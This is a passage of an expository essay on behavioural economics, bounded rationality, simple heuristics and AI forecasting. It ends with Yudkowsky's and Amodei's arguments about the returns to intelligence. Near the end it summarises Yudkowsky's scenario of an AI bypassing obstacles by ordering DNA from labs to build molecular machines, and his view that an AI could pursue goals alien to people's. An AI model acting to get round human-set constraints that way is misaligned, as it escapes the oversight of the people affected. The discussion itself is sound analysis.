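V = 0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −32

Refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses. The prize would have to reach about $274 before she accepted. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked the students what prize would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202, so the estimates only roughly describe even the people they came from.

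The most distinctive prediction concerns long shots and near-certainties. The students' median answers were as follows.

| Gamble | Average result | Sure amount judged equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

Someone who values a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14 will buy lottery tickets, and someone who would pay $8 to avoid a 5 percent risk of losing $100 will buy overpriced insurance. The same person may well do both. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

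The students received a flat fee whatever they chose, so one could object that people don't think hard about imaginary money. But Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Colin Camerer in which several hundred subjects gave much the same answers whether or not they played the gambles for real. In experiments in Beijing, students who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session still valued long shots at more than the average payout.

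### What refusing a small bet implies

A logarithmic utility function cannot explain Chloe's refusal unless she owns very little. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that a more sharply curved function does not solve the problem, because it predicts absurd behaviour when the stakes are larger.

Her refusal means that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. If her utility curve flattens as wealth rises, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. If she would also refuse the bet when she was richer, the value of a dollar must fall by at least one eleventh with every extra $210 she owns. An extra $21,000 repeats that fall 100 times, leaving a dollar worth less to her than a hundredth of a cent is worth now.

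The value of everything she could ever win, measured in today's dollars, is then at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

So she would refuse an even chance of losing $2,310 or winning a billion. Rabin's more careful calculation shows that she would refuse even if she could lose only $1,000. A similar result holds if we assume only that she refuses the small bet whenever she has less than $300,000. At $290,000, she must then also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

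Many people refuse the small bet, but almost no one would refuse the large one. Rabin concluded that a utility curve over total wealth cannot explain their caution, and suggested loss aversion instead. Chloe's reference point rises as she gets richer, so she can dislike small losses at any level of wealth without becoming indifferent to a fortune. With the 1992 estimates, she would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning about $2,740.

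### Plans that change when the day comes

People also reverse their preferences as a choice gets closer. Suppose a man is considering a run on Saturday that takes 6 units of effort that day and brings 8 units of better health later. He has present bias, which means he multiplies the value of anything in the future by a factor β, here 0.7. On Friday both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so he values the run at 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and plans to go. On Saturday the effort is immediate, so he values the run at 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and doesn't go.

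An exponential discounter who planned the run on Friday would still take it on Saturday.

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of American health clubs and found that members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. These members paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Many had probably expected to go more often than they did. But a member who foresaw his own laziness might still have chosen the contract so that the price of a visit could not be an excuse to stay home. We therefore cannot tell from the records alone whether members forecast badly or committed themselves deliberately.

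Experiments with payments at different dates show less present bias than experiments with work. In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found very little inconsistency when subjects divided money between dates, and considerably more when they divided tedious tasks. This makes sense, because someone who receives money today doesn't have to spend it today. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 220 estimates, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Camerer found present bias on average, along with modest signs that researchers over-report it.

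### Errors of belief

In the early 1970s Kahneman and Tversky told subjects that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 men, and asked how likely a particular description was to be of an engineer. One group heard that the 100 included 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another heard the reverse. The first group's average answer was 50 percent, and the second's was 55 percent. By Bayes's rule, if 50 percent was right for the first group, the second should have answered about 84 percent.

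Without a description, the subjects used the proportions correctly and answered 30 or 70 percent. But when they read a description that gave no clue to the man's profession, both groups answered 50 percent. This is base-rate neglect, in which people ignore the background frequency when given a vivid detail, or even an uninformative one.

The economist David K. Levine, in *Behavioral Theories I*, doubts that the error survives in decisions that matter. He points out that police investigating a woman's murder rarely rule out her husband merely because he is meek. This illustrates how experience can teach base rates, but one example is weak evidence about people who lack a detective's experience.

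Overextrapolation is an error about change over time. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, describe an experiment by Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues in which people saw 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Each value followed the rule

x_t = μ + ρ × x_(t−1) + ε_t

where ρ measures how much of the last value carries over and ε is random noise. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it was. Suppose the series averages 100, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 120. The best forecast is 110, but someone who takes ρ to be 0.8 will say 116. An investor who makes this mistake pays too much for a company after a good year.

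Both errors are what Bernheim and colleagues call characterization failures. They are the clearest cases in which better reasoning would improve the choice, because data can show that the forecaster is wrong.

### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer a few cents. Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the game in 1982, and hundreds of experiments have followed. Proposers offer about 40 percent of the sum on average, and responders reject offers below 20 percent roughly half the time.

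Generous offers are weaker evidence than rejections. A selfish proposer who expects the responder to reject $1 may offer $4 to be safe, and people do give less when the recipient cannot refuse. But a responder who rejects $2 gives up $2 and gains no money in return.

A player who rejects $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game can still be consistent. Suppose she values an offer at her own payoff minus half the amount by which the other player is ahead. This is a simple case of a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. An offer of $2 leaves her $6 behind and is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she rejects it and both players get nothing, which is worth 0 to her. An offer of $4 is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so she accepts. Her ranking of the outcomes is complete and transitive, and she chooses the one she ranks highest.

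James Andreoni and John Miller tested this in 2002. They gave subjects a series of budgets to divide with a stranger and varied the price of giving, so that a dollar given up might add two dollars to the stranger's payoff or only 50 cents. Over 98 percent of the subjects made choices consistent with maximising some utility function, so they passed the same kind of test that the school cook failed with her apples and potatoes.

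Fairness therefore contradicts the assumption of self-interest but not the rest of the model. Levine makes the same point from the critics' side. He notes that in the same year Edgeworth declared self-interest the first principle of economics, he also allowed for consumers who care about one another's consumption.

### How the experiments have held up

Most of the findings behind prospect theory held up in their largest direct test, whereas many other famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 problems from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original for 94 percent of the problems and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems, but 77 percent of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

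Ruggeri and colleagues looked for six effects in 19 countries. Five appeared in every country, including the effect of describing the same money in two ways. The weakest result was for the reflection effect, the switch from caution about gains to gambling over losses. One of the comparisons that test it came out as expected in only 16 percent of the countries.

They also calculate that prospect theory can account for 91 percent of the choices and expected utility theory for 44 percent. The comparison favours prospect theory, because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. Still, 47 percent of the choices fit only prospect theory.

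The evidence on loss aversion is more complicated. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ and found a mean of 1.955, not far below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Two earlier meta-analyses of narrower sets of studies found lower values, one of 1.31 for financial gambles and the other between 1.49 and 1.73 for choices among consumer brands (Healthcare Economist, *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, 2024).

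Most such studies used students, who turn out to be unusual. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60 percent took it, compared with 28 percent of a sample of undergraduates. Economists asked to predict the result had guessed 30 percent for both groups.

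Only 39 percent of these Americans preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so they were not simply fond of gambling. Chapman and colleagues estimate from three representative surveys that about half of Americans weigh losses less heavily than gains, and that loss aversion is more common among people who score well on cognitive tests. People do seem to treat losses differently from gains, as in prospect theory, but some weigh losses more heavily and others less.

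The newest evidence on the rest of the theory comes from *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and 52,000 subjects. On average, people respond too weakly to differences in probability, with a sensitivity of 0.68 where 1 would mean a full response. A new study is 99 percent likely to find the same tendency. The size of this tendency varies between studies, and their design and choice of subjects explain only about a fifth of the variation.

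The best single predictor of the estimates was the method experimenters used to elicit choices, such as a list of sure amounts or a series of single questions. This is a difficulty for prospect theory, in which the estimates are meant to describe a person's preferences.

Some other findings have held up less well. Dan Ariely and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who had first written down a high number from their social security card bid more for goods such as a cordless keyboard. When Levine and two co-authors ran a similar experiment, the effect was far smaller, and for the keyboard it was reversed. Levine also cites Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler on the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for a mug you own than you would pay to get it. The gap vanished when they trained subjects thoroughly in the unfamiliar bidding procedure. Later experimenters confirmed this for mugs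 but found that a gap remained for lottery tickets, so confusion about the procedure probably explains part of the effect.

### Pension defaults and nudges

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs up new workers at a standard contribution rate unless they opt out. Workers have the same options as when they had to sign up themselves, and the form takes minutes, so someone with consistent preferences and no trouble making decisions would save the same amount under either system.

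Workers depart from the model when they decide whether to join a retirement savings plan. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* presents figures in which about 55 percent of workers who had to sign up themselves had joined by their second month, and 80 percent by their twentieth. Participation was far higher among those enrolled automatically. Governments and employers took notice, and about 40 percent of US private-sector workers now take part in plans with automatic enrolment, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*.

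Higher enrolment has produced much less extra saving than it first appeared to produce. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine pension plans over the longer run. Workers often left their jobs before they had full rights to the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Where the default also raised the contribution rate each year, only 40 percent of workers accepted the first increase. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, and the automatic increases added another 0.3 percent.

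At firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases together, saving would have risen by 3.5 percent of income if workers had stayed put and accepted every increase. The Center for Retirement Research, in *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, reports that actual behaviour reduced the gain to 0.8 percent. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, treated the study as another example of a published effect that shrinks on closer inspection.

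That reading is slightly unfair to the early studies. They measured enrolment correctly but did not measure what workers did next, and several of the same economists carried out the later work. A worker who empties her pension between jobs may be short-sighted, or she may need the money for rent. If she needs it for rent, neither a default nor clearer thinking will make her a saver.

Automatic enrolment is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and prices unchanged. Others include reminder letters and simpler forms. In 2022 DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that test such changes for government agencies. The average nudge in the journals raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered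 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 4 points. The result will be statistically significant only if it comes out at about 8 points or more. If journals print only significant results, the published average will be several times too high. Most of the remaining gap reflects differences between the nudges themselves.

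The same year, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is substantial. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that year, corrected for publication bias, and got 0.04, with a range that included zero. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished. An average over reminder letters, cafeteria layouts and pension defaults may also describe none of them well. The nudge units' figures are better evidence because they include the trials that failed. An extra 1.4 percentage points is small, but may be worth having if a letter costs almost nothing to change.

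### A list of anomalies?

Many economists complain that behavioural economics is a collection of anomalies with no theory to unite them. With loss aversion, present bias, overconfidence and dozens of other effects to choose from, an analyst can always find one to explain what has already happened. Prospect theory also allows this kind of after-the-fact explanation. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, so an insurer cannot use the theory to predict whether a household will want cover against a rare flood.

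Levine adds that behavioural economists concentrate on trivial deviations and that prospect theory has had no impact on economics. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Ruggeri and colleagues' observation that the 1979 paper on prospect theory has become the most cited in economics.

Rabin set out the best reply in 2013. He urged economists to write each psychological finding as a small extension of the standard model, with a parameter that can switch it off, and to use the extended model wherever they would have used the old one. For example, when β, the parameter for present bias, is 1, a person discounts the future exponentially, as the standard model assumes. Similarly, a responder in the ultimatum game who does not mind getting less than the proposer accepts any positive offer. The rational model is then a special case that the data can support or reject. An economist who has estimated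 β from gym visits must use the same value to predict credit-card debt, or explain why it should differ.

Chapman and colleagues provide some support for this programme. People who tolerated losses in the survey's bets were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in shares, while the usual measures of risk aversion predicted little. But Imai and colleagues found so much scatter that parameters from one experiment poorly predict the size of the effect in the next.

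Separate extensions also do not establish a common cause. Imai and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems may be one, because Ryan Oprea has reproduced some of the typical distortions of probability in tasks that are just as complicated but involve no risk.

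## The case for simple rules in an uncertain world

Behavioural economists usually measure people's choices against those of an ideal calculator. Researchers in another tradition, which the American social scientist Herbert Simon began in the 1950s, ask how well someone with limited information, time and computing power could have done. Simon called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. They argue that shortcuts often serve people well, and some argue that a simple rule can beat an elaborate calculation even when time and computing power are plentiful. If they are right, part of the apparent shortfall in human decisions is not real, so more capability would not correct it.

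### Good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a person selling a house who gets offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. She sets an aspiration level, a price she would regard as satisfactory, and takes the first offer that reaches it. She lowers the level if offers keep falling short and raises it if good offers come easily. Simon later named this procedure satisficing.

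He also worked out what a perfect calculator would do. On any day, the lowest price worth accepting equals the average price the seller can expect if she refuses today and chooses perfectly afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, and she must sell by the fifth day. On the last day she takes whatever comes, which averages $250,000. On the fourth day she should therefore refuse anything lower, so her expected price from that day on is

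0.5 × $275,000 + 0.5 × $250,000 = $262,500

That figure is also the lowest price she should accept on the third day. Working back to the first day gives a threshold of about $274,200 and an average sale price of about $277,500.

To calculate this, the seller would need to know the chances of every offer on every remaining day, which real sellers don't know. Suppose instead that she asks for $290,000 on the first day, lowers her price by $10,000 a day, and accepts any offer on the fifth. She gets about $275,300 on average, less than 1 percent below the best possible result. But if she starts at $340,000 and lowers her price at the same rate, she refuses every offer for four days and averages $250,000, no more than if she had taken the first offer. Satisficing works only if the aspiration level is reasonable, which is why Simon's seller adjusts hers as she sees the offers.

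*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes a study of online used-car dealers. Nearly all of them start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells, waiting less time between cuts where more competitors are nearby. Two nearly identical cars on one lot can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer. A standard equilibrium model fits the average price and the spread of prices in this market, as Friedman would have hoped, but it does not predict how a dealer changes the price of a particular car.

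### Problems too large to solve

Unlike the house seller, who lacks information, a chess player has all the information but not the time to use it. Simon estimated that from the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each side can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number of variations he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Everyday planning problems grow in the same way. A delivery driver with 20 stops, counting the depot, can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would take almost two years to check them all. With 30 stops, it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Algorithms can skip most of the routes and often find excellent ones, but no known method for finding the best route stays fast on every such problem as the number of stops grows. Scheduling and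 capital budgeting are also problems of this kind, according to Artinger and colleagues.

More computing power still helps here. Chess programs cannot play perfectly, but they find better moves than people do because they examine far more positions. Simon separated the question of how to act sensibly within one's limits from the question of how to extend them. A chess player may do as well as anyone could within her limits and still lose to a program that can examine more positions.

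There are also problems that nobody can state completely. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility assumes that the agent can list every relevant state of the world. He gave planning a picnic as an example of a decision outside its scope, because the planner can't think of everything that might happen.

### When a cruder rule predicts better

Most people assume that a shortcut saves effort at the price of some accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks this is often wrong. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain why with a standard result from statistics:

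total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and what a method would predict on average. Variance measures how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is the variation that would remain even if we knew the true pattern.

Suppose a bakery chain opens a new branch that will sell an average of 110 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 30. The manager doesn't know these figures. She could predict each day's sales from the average for the whole chain, which is 100. That prediction has a bias of 10 and no variance. Or she could use the new branch's own average so far, which has no bias but has a variance of 900 divided by the number of days observed. Both predictions are also subject to the same noise, the day-to-day variance in sales of 900.

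| Days of sales so far | Error using the chain's average | Error using the branch's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 925 |

For the first week the manager does better to ignore her own branch's sales, even though looking at them costs her nothing.

Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the sampled temperatures more closely, but a fairly simple curve best predicted temperatures on the other days. The most flexible curves predicted less well because they had also fitted random variation in the sample.

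Gigerenzer's best-known rule is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores the other clues. Otherwise she goes on to the next clue. In 20 studies on subjects ranging from biology to economics, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Decision theorists who predicted the result had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

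Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which people use it. Take-the-best does not suit every environment. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, it did worse than a more laborious version that takes account of the overlap between clues.

The bakery manager could do better by combining the two averages. After four days, the best mix gives her own branch about 31 percent of the weight and has an error of 969, lower than either method alone. To find that mix, she needs to know how far branches typically stray from the chain's average, which she could learn from the other branches' records. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, note that take-the-best itself can be seen as an approximation to Bayesian reasoning by someone who strongly expects one clue to matter most. Gigerenzer's results refute the idea that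 someone who uses a simple rule must be thinking badly, but they don't show that less intelligence is better, because a capable forecaster would know when to use such a rule.

### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. To apply his method to 50 assets, an investor has to estimate each asset's average return and volatility, along with 1,225 correlations between pairs. The investor could instead put one-fiftieth of the money in each asset, which requires no estimates.

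*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of how a small estimation error can produce an extreme portfolio under Markowitz's formula. Two assets each return 8 percent a year on average, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99, so the investor should split her money evenly. If she overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, the formula puts 635 percent of her money into it, financed by selling the second asset short.

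DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous ten years of data, formed the portfolio and recorded the next month's return. They compared the results by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility. The figures below are for Markowitz's original method.

| Assets | Equal shares | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data |
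|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| International share indexes | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| US portfolios sorted by size and value | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Optimising would have doubled or tripled the ratio in two of the three cases if the inputs had been known perfectly, but with estimated inputs it did worse than equal shares in all three. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares, although most include some correction for estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform them with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50.

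Gigerenzer has told this as a story in which investors should wait until the year 2500 before switching to the complicated method. Collins objects in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the underlying research is less clear-cut. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark and did not recommend them. One model that ignores estimated returns, is designed only to reduce risk and forbids short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in most of their data, though the difference was seldom statistically significant.

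Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy consistently beat equal shares, but more of them beat it in particular cases than before. Markowitz's method scored 0.42 on the portfolios sorted by size and value, where equal shares scored 0.19, but on industry portfolios it scored 0.06 and equal shares scored 0.22. An investor who knew in advance which case applied would gain a great deal.

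The losing investors needed centuries more data or better assumptions about which patterns in the data to trust. A more capable investor might supply those assumptions. A faster computer would not have helped, since solving Markowitz's equations takes almost no time.

### Counting the cost of thought

Some researchers accept that people use shortcuts but keep the idea that they optimise. In resource-rational analysis, which comes from psychology, a person uses the way of thinking that gives the best results after subtracting the cost of the time and effort. Economists have a related theory called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed, in which people choose how much information to take in. The agent maximises

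E[U] − κ × I

where E[U] is expected utility, I is the amount of information she absorbs, measured by how much it reduces her uncertainty, and κ is the cost of each unit.

Suppose an employee must choose between two health plans. One is better for her by d dollars a year, and before she studies them each is equally likely to be the better one. In the standard version of the theory, she picks the right plan with probability

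1 / (1 + e^(−d/κ))

If κ is $50, she chooses correctly 88 percent of the time when $100 is at stake, but only 55 percent of the time when $10 is. Like the shopper who buys her usual rice without reading the other labels, she isn't making a mistake in the second case. If a comparison tool cuts κ to $5, she will find the better plan 88 percent of the time when $10 is at stake.

The worry is that a theorist can explain any behaviour this way. If the employee overlooks a plan that would save her $1,000, the theorist can say that considering it would have taken her too much effort that day. Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the concern that, without clear constraints, everything could count as optimal in some form.

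The reply is to estimate the cost from one set of choices and then test it on another. If the employee is right 88 percent of the time when $100 is at stake, the cost κ is about $50, and she should be right about 98 percent of the time when $200 is at stake. If she does no better at $200, the theory with that cost is wrong. Rabin asked behavioural economists to test their own theories in the same way.

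Deciding how much to think also takes thought. An agent who tried to optimise that decision would have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues conclude that some part of the mind must end this regress by following a fixed procedure, perhaps one shaped by learning or evolution, so people can at best approximate the optimum. Simon recognised part of the problem in 1955, when he wrote that people generally don't know how much effort further search would take.

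If people use shortcuts to save effort, as resource-rational theorists argue, then an assistant that makes thinking almost effortless should improve their choices. If they use shortcuts because the data are few and noisy, as Gigerenzer argues, the assistant will help only by finding more data or making better assumptions.

### How predictable are political events?

With the information she has, the bakery manager can't reduce her error below the noise term by any method. Suppose rain explains 500 of the noise term's 900. She could then reduce the noise to about 400 by checking the weather forecast, as long as the forecast is accurate. A program that calculates her averages in a millisecond would save her time but wouldn't improve the predictions. If the remaining 400 comes from the whims of thousands of passers-by, neither computing nor any data she could realistically collect will remove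 it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the world is unpredictable, like those passers-by. In a passage that the blog Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their claim is about the limits of predicting the world, while the AI researcher François Chollet's view is that intelligence itself has an optimality bound.

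Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, her score will average

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

If p is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.21, while someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22. But nobody knows p for an election, so a score of 0.22 could come from a slightly wrong forecast of one event or a perfect forecast of a less predictable one. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence, such as whether a new kind of forecaster can outperform the best existing ones.

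AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of the best language models on the ForecastBench benchmark. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level.

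Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, while the machines keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where professional forecasters and bots compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the team of top bots against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

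| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far in these head-to-head contests, where AI has drawn level with the best people without clearly passing them. This is weaker support for their explanation, because AI and the best people may both be near the limit, or AI may be about to pass them. If the best people are near the limit, the bots' score should stay close to zero in the coming seasons. Two close seasons after such a rapid rise are too few to tell.

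Prediction markets offer a harder test, since their prices already combine the views of many traders. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, that ForecastBench had tested by August. None reliably beat the market price it had been given. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This may not show better forecasting, since winners are more likely than losers to talk about their results, and a program can also profit by reacting to news a few minutes before other traders. Still, if several such systems keep making money on slow-moving questions, human forecasters cannot have reached the limit of what is predictable.

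In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI systems have caught up with human forecasters by researching faster, even though their judgment is generally worse. They can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files, while most human forecasters would have relied on a rough impression.

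Some of this makes forecasting cheaper, which is valuable even if the forecasts are no more accurate, because a town council that could never have hired a team of superforecasters can now afford something similar. Reading the Ethiopian files makes better use of data and reduces error that only looked irreducible. Noahpinion suggests that machines may also find regularities too complicated for any person to state, as they have in human language. Some of what people treat as noise may therefore be patterns that a machine can detect.

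In chaotic systems, even excellent data allow useful forecasts only a short way ahead. Suppose a small error in measuring the present state doubles every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and the next thousandfold improvement would add another 20.

A person making a decision also needs to know how her choice would change the chances of each outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A party choosing between two candidates needs to know how each would do if nominated. It can nominate only one, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

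## The argument that more intelligence brings better outcomes

A party that could forecast elections better would choose better candidates. Many people who work on AI expect greater intelligence to bring similar gains in medicine, engineering and government. Their argument has four premises.

1. Outcomes depend on decisions.
2. Decisions fall short of the best possible because people can think only so well and so fast.
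3. More cognitive capability removes that shortfall.
4. Other inputs, such as materials, time and cooperation, do not hold the result back, or intelligence finds ways round them.

Few people state the argument this bluntly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have written two of the strongest defences of a similar argument, and both qualify it.

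### Intelligence as steering

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence in terms an economist would recognise. An agent ranks possible futures, and its intelligence is its ability to steer the world efficiently, in many domains, toward the ones it ranks highly. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a board toward a win against Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. A human engineer can look at a beehive and a beaver dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. On this definition, greater intelligence leads to outcomes the agent prefers almost as a matter of logic, but the size of the gains is still unknown.

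Yudkowsky is mainly interested in what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". To show what this depends on, Yudkowsky describes a chain reaction in uranium, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. Suppose an AI makes an improvement worth 100 units, and each improvement makes possible another k times as large. If k is 0.5, the gains never total more than 200. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement alone is worth more than 11,700.

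The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them emerged late. At the same k without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software would improve faster than one that needs a new chip factory for each improvement.

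Yudkowsky also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that returns diminish. In many search problems, each further step of progress requires several times as much computing power as the last. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's speed adds roughly the same number of rating points. If each doubling adds 50 points, a program with 16 times the computing power gains 200 and, by the standard rating formula, should score 76 percent against the original. Another factor of 16 raises that to 91 percent. Whether this is a poor return depends on what a win is worth. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that such problems don't imply AI will be weak, because a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in results.

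Yudkowsky doubts that the returns to thinking are as poor as the chess figures suggest. He points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though the later step greatly improved how well our ancestors could think. He admits that this comparison is a gross simplification. It is also better evidence of how hard it is to produce a better brain than of what the brain can then achieve, which has depended heavily on tools and knowledge built up over generations.

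He reasons about the problem of other inputs as economists do. A rational agent will try to remove an obstacle, bypass it or reorganise its activities around it, whereas uranium cannot push out a rod that slows its reaction. In his most dramatic scenario, an AI without a factory emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines.

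But an agent that looks for a way round an obstacle may not find one. A perfectly rational shopper with $10 can still spend only $10. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI also learns to predict the structure of proteins. AlphaFold, a specialised AI program, largely did this in 2020, but nobody has since built the molecular factories he describes. His AI could also carry out the later steps, so this doesn't refute him, but solving one hard problem in a chain may change little until someone solves the others.

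Yudkowsky does not think that more intelligence is necessarily good for people. He holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so an AI that cared only about paperclips would use its abilities to make paperclips. He thinks large returns to intelligence would make both better and worse futures possible. "Better outcomes" therefore means outcomes that the agent itself ranks higher, and people benefit only if its ranking is close enough to theirs.

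### Planes and pilots

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) sets aside the problem of goals and asks what AI could do if all goes well. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This progress would include preventing nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan to about 150.

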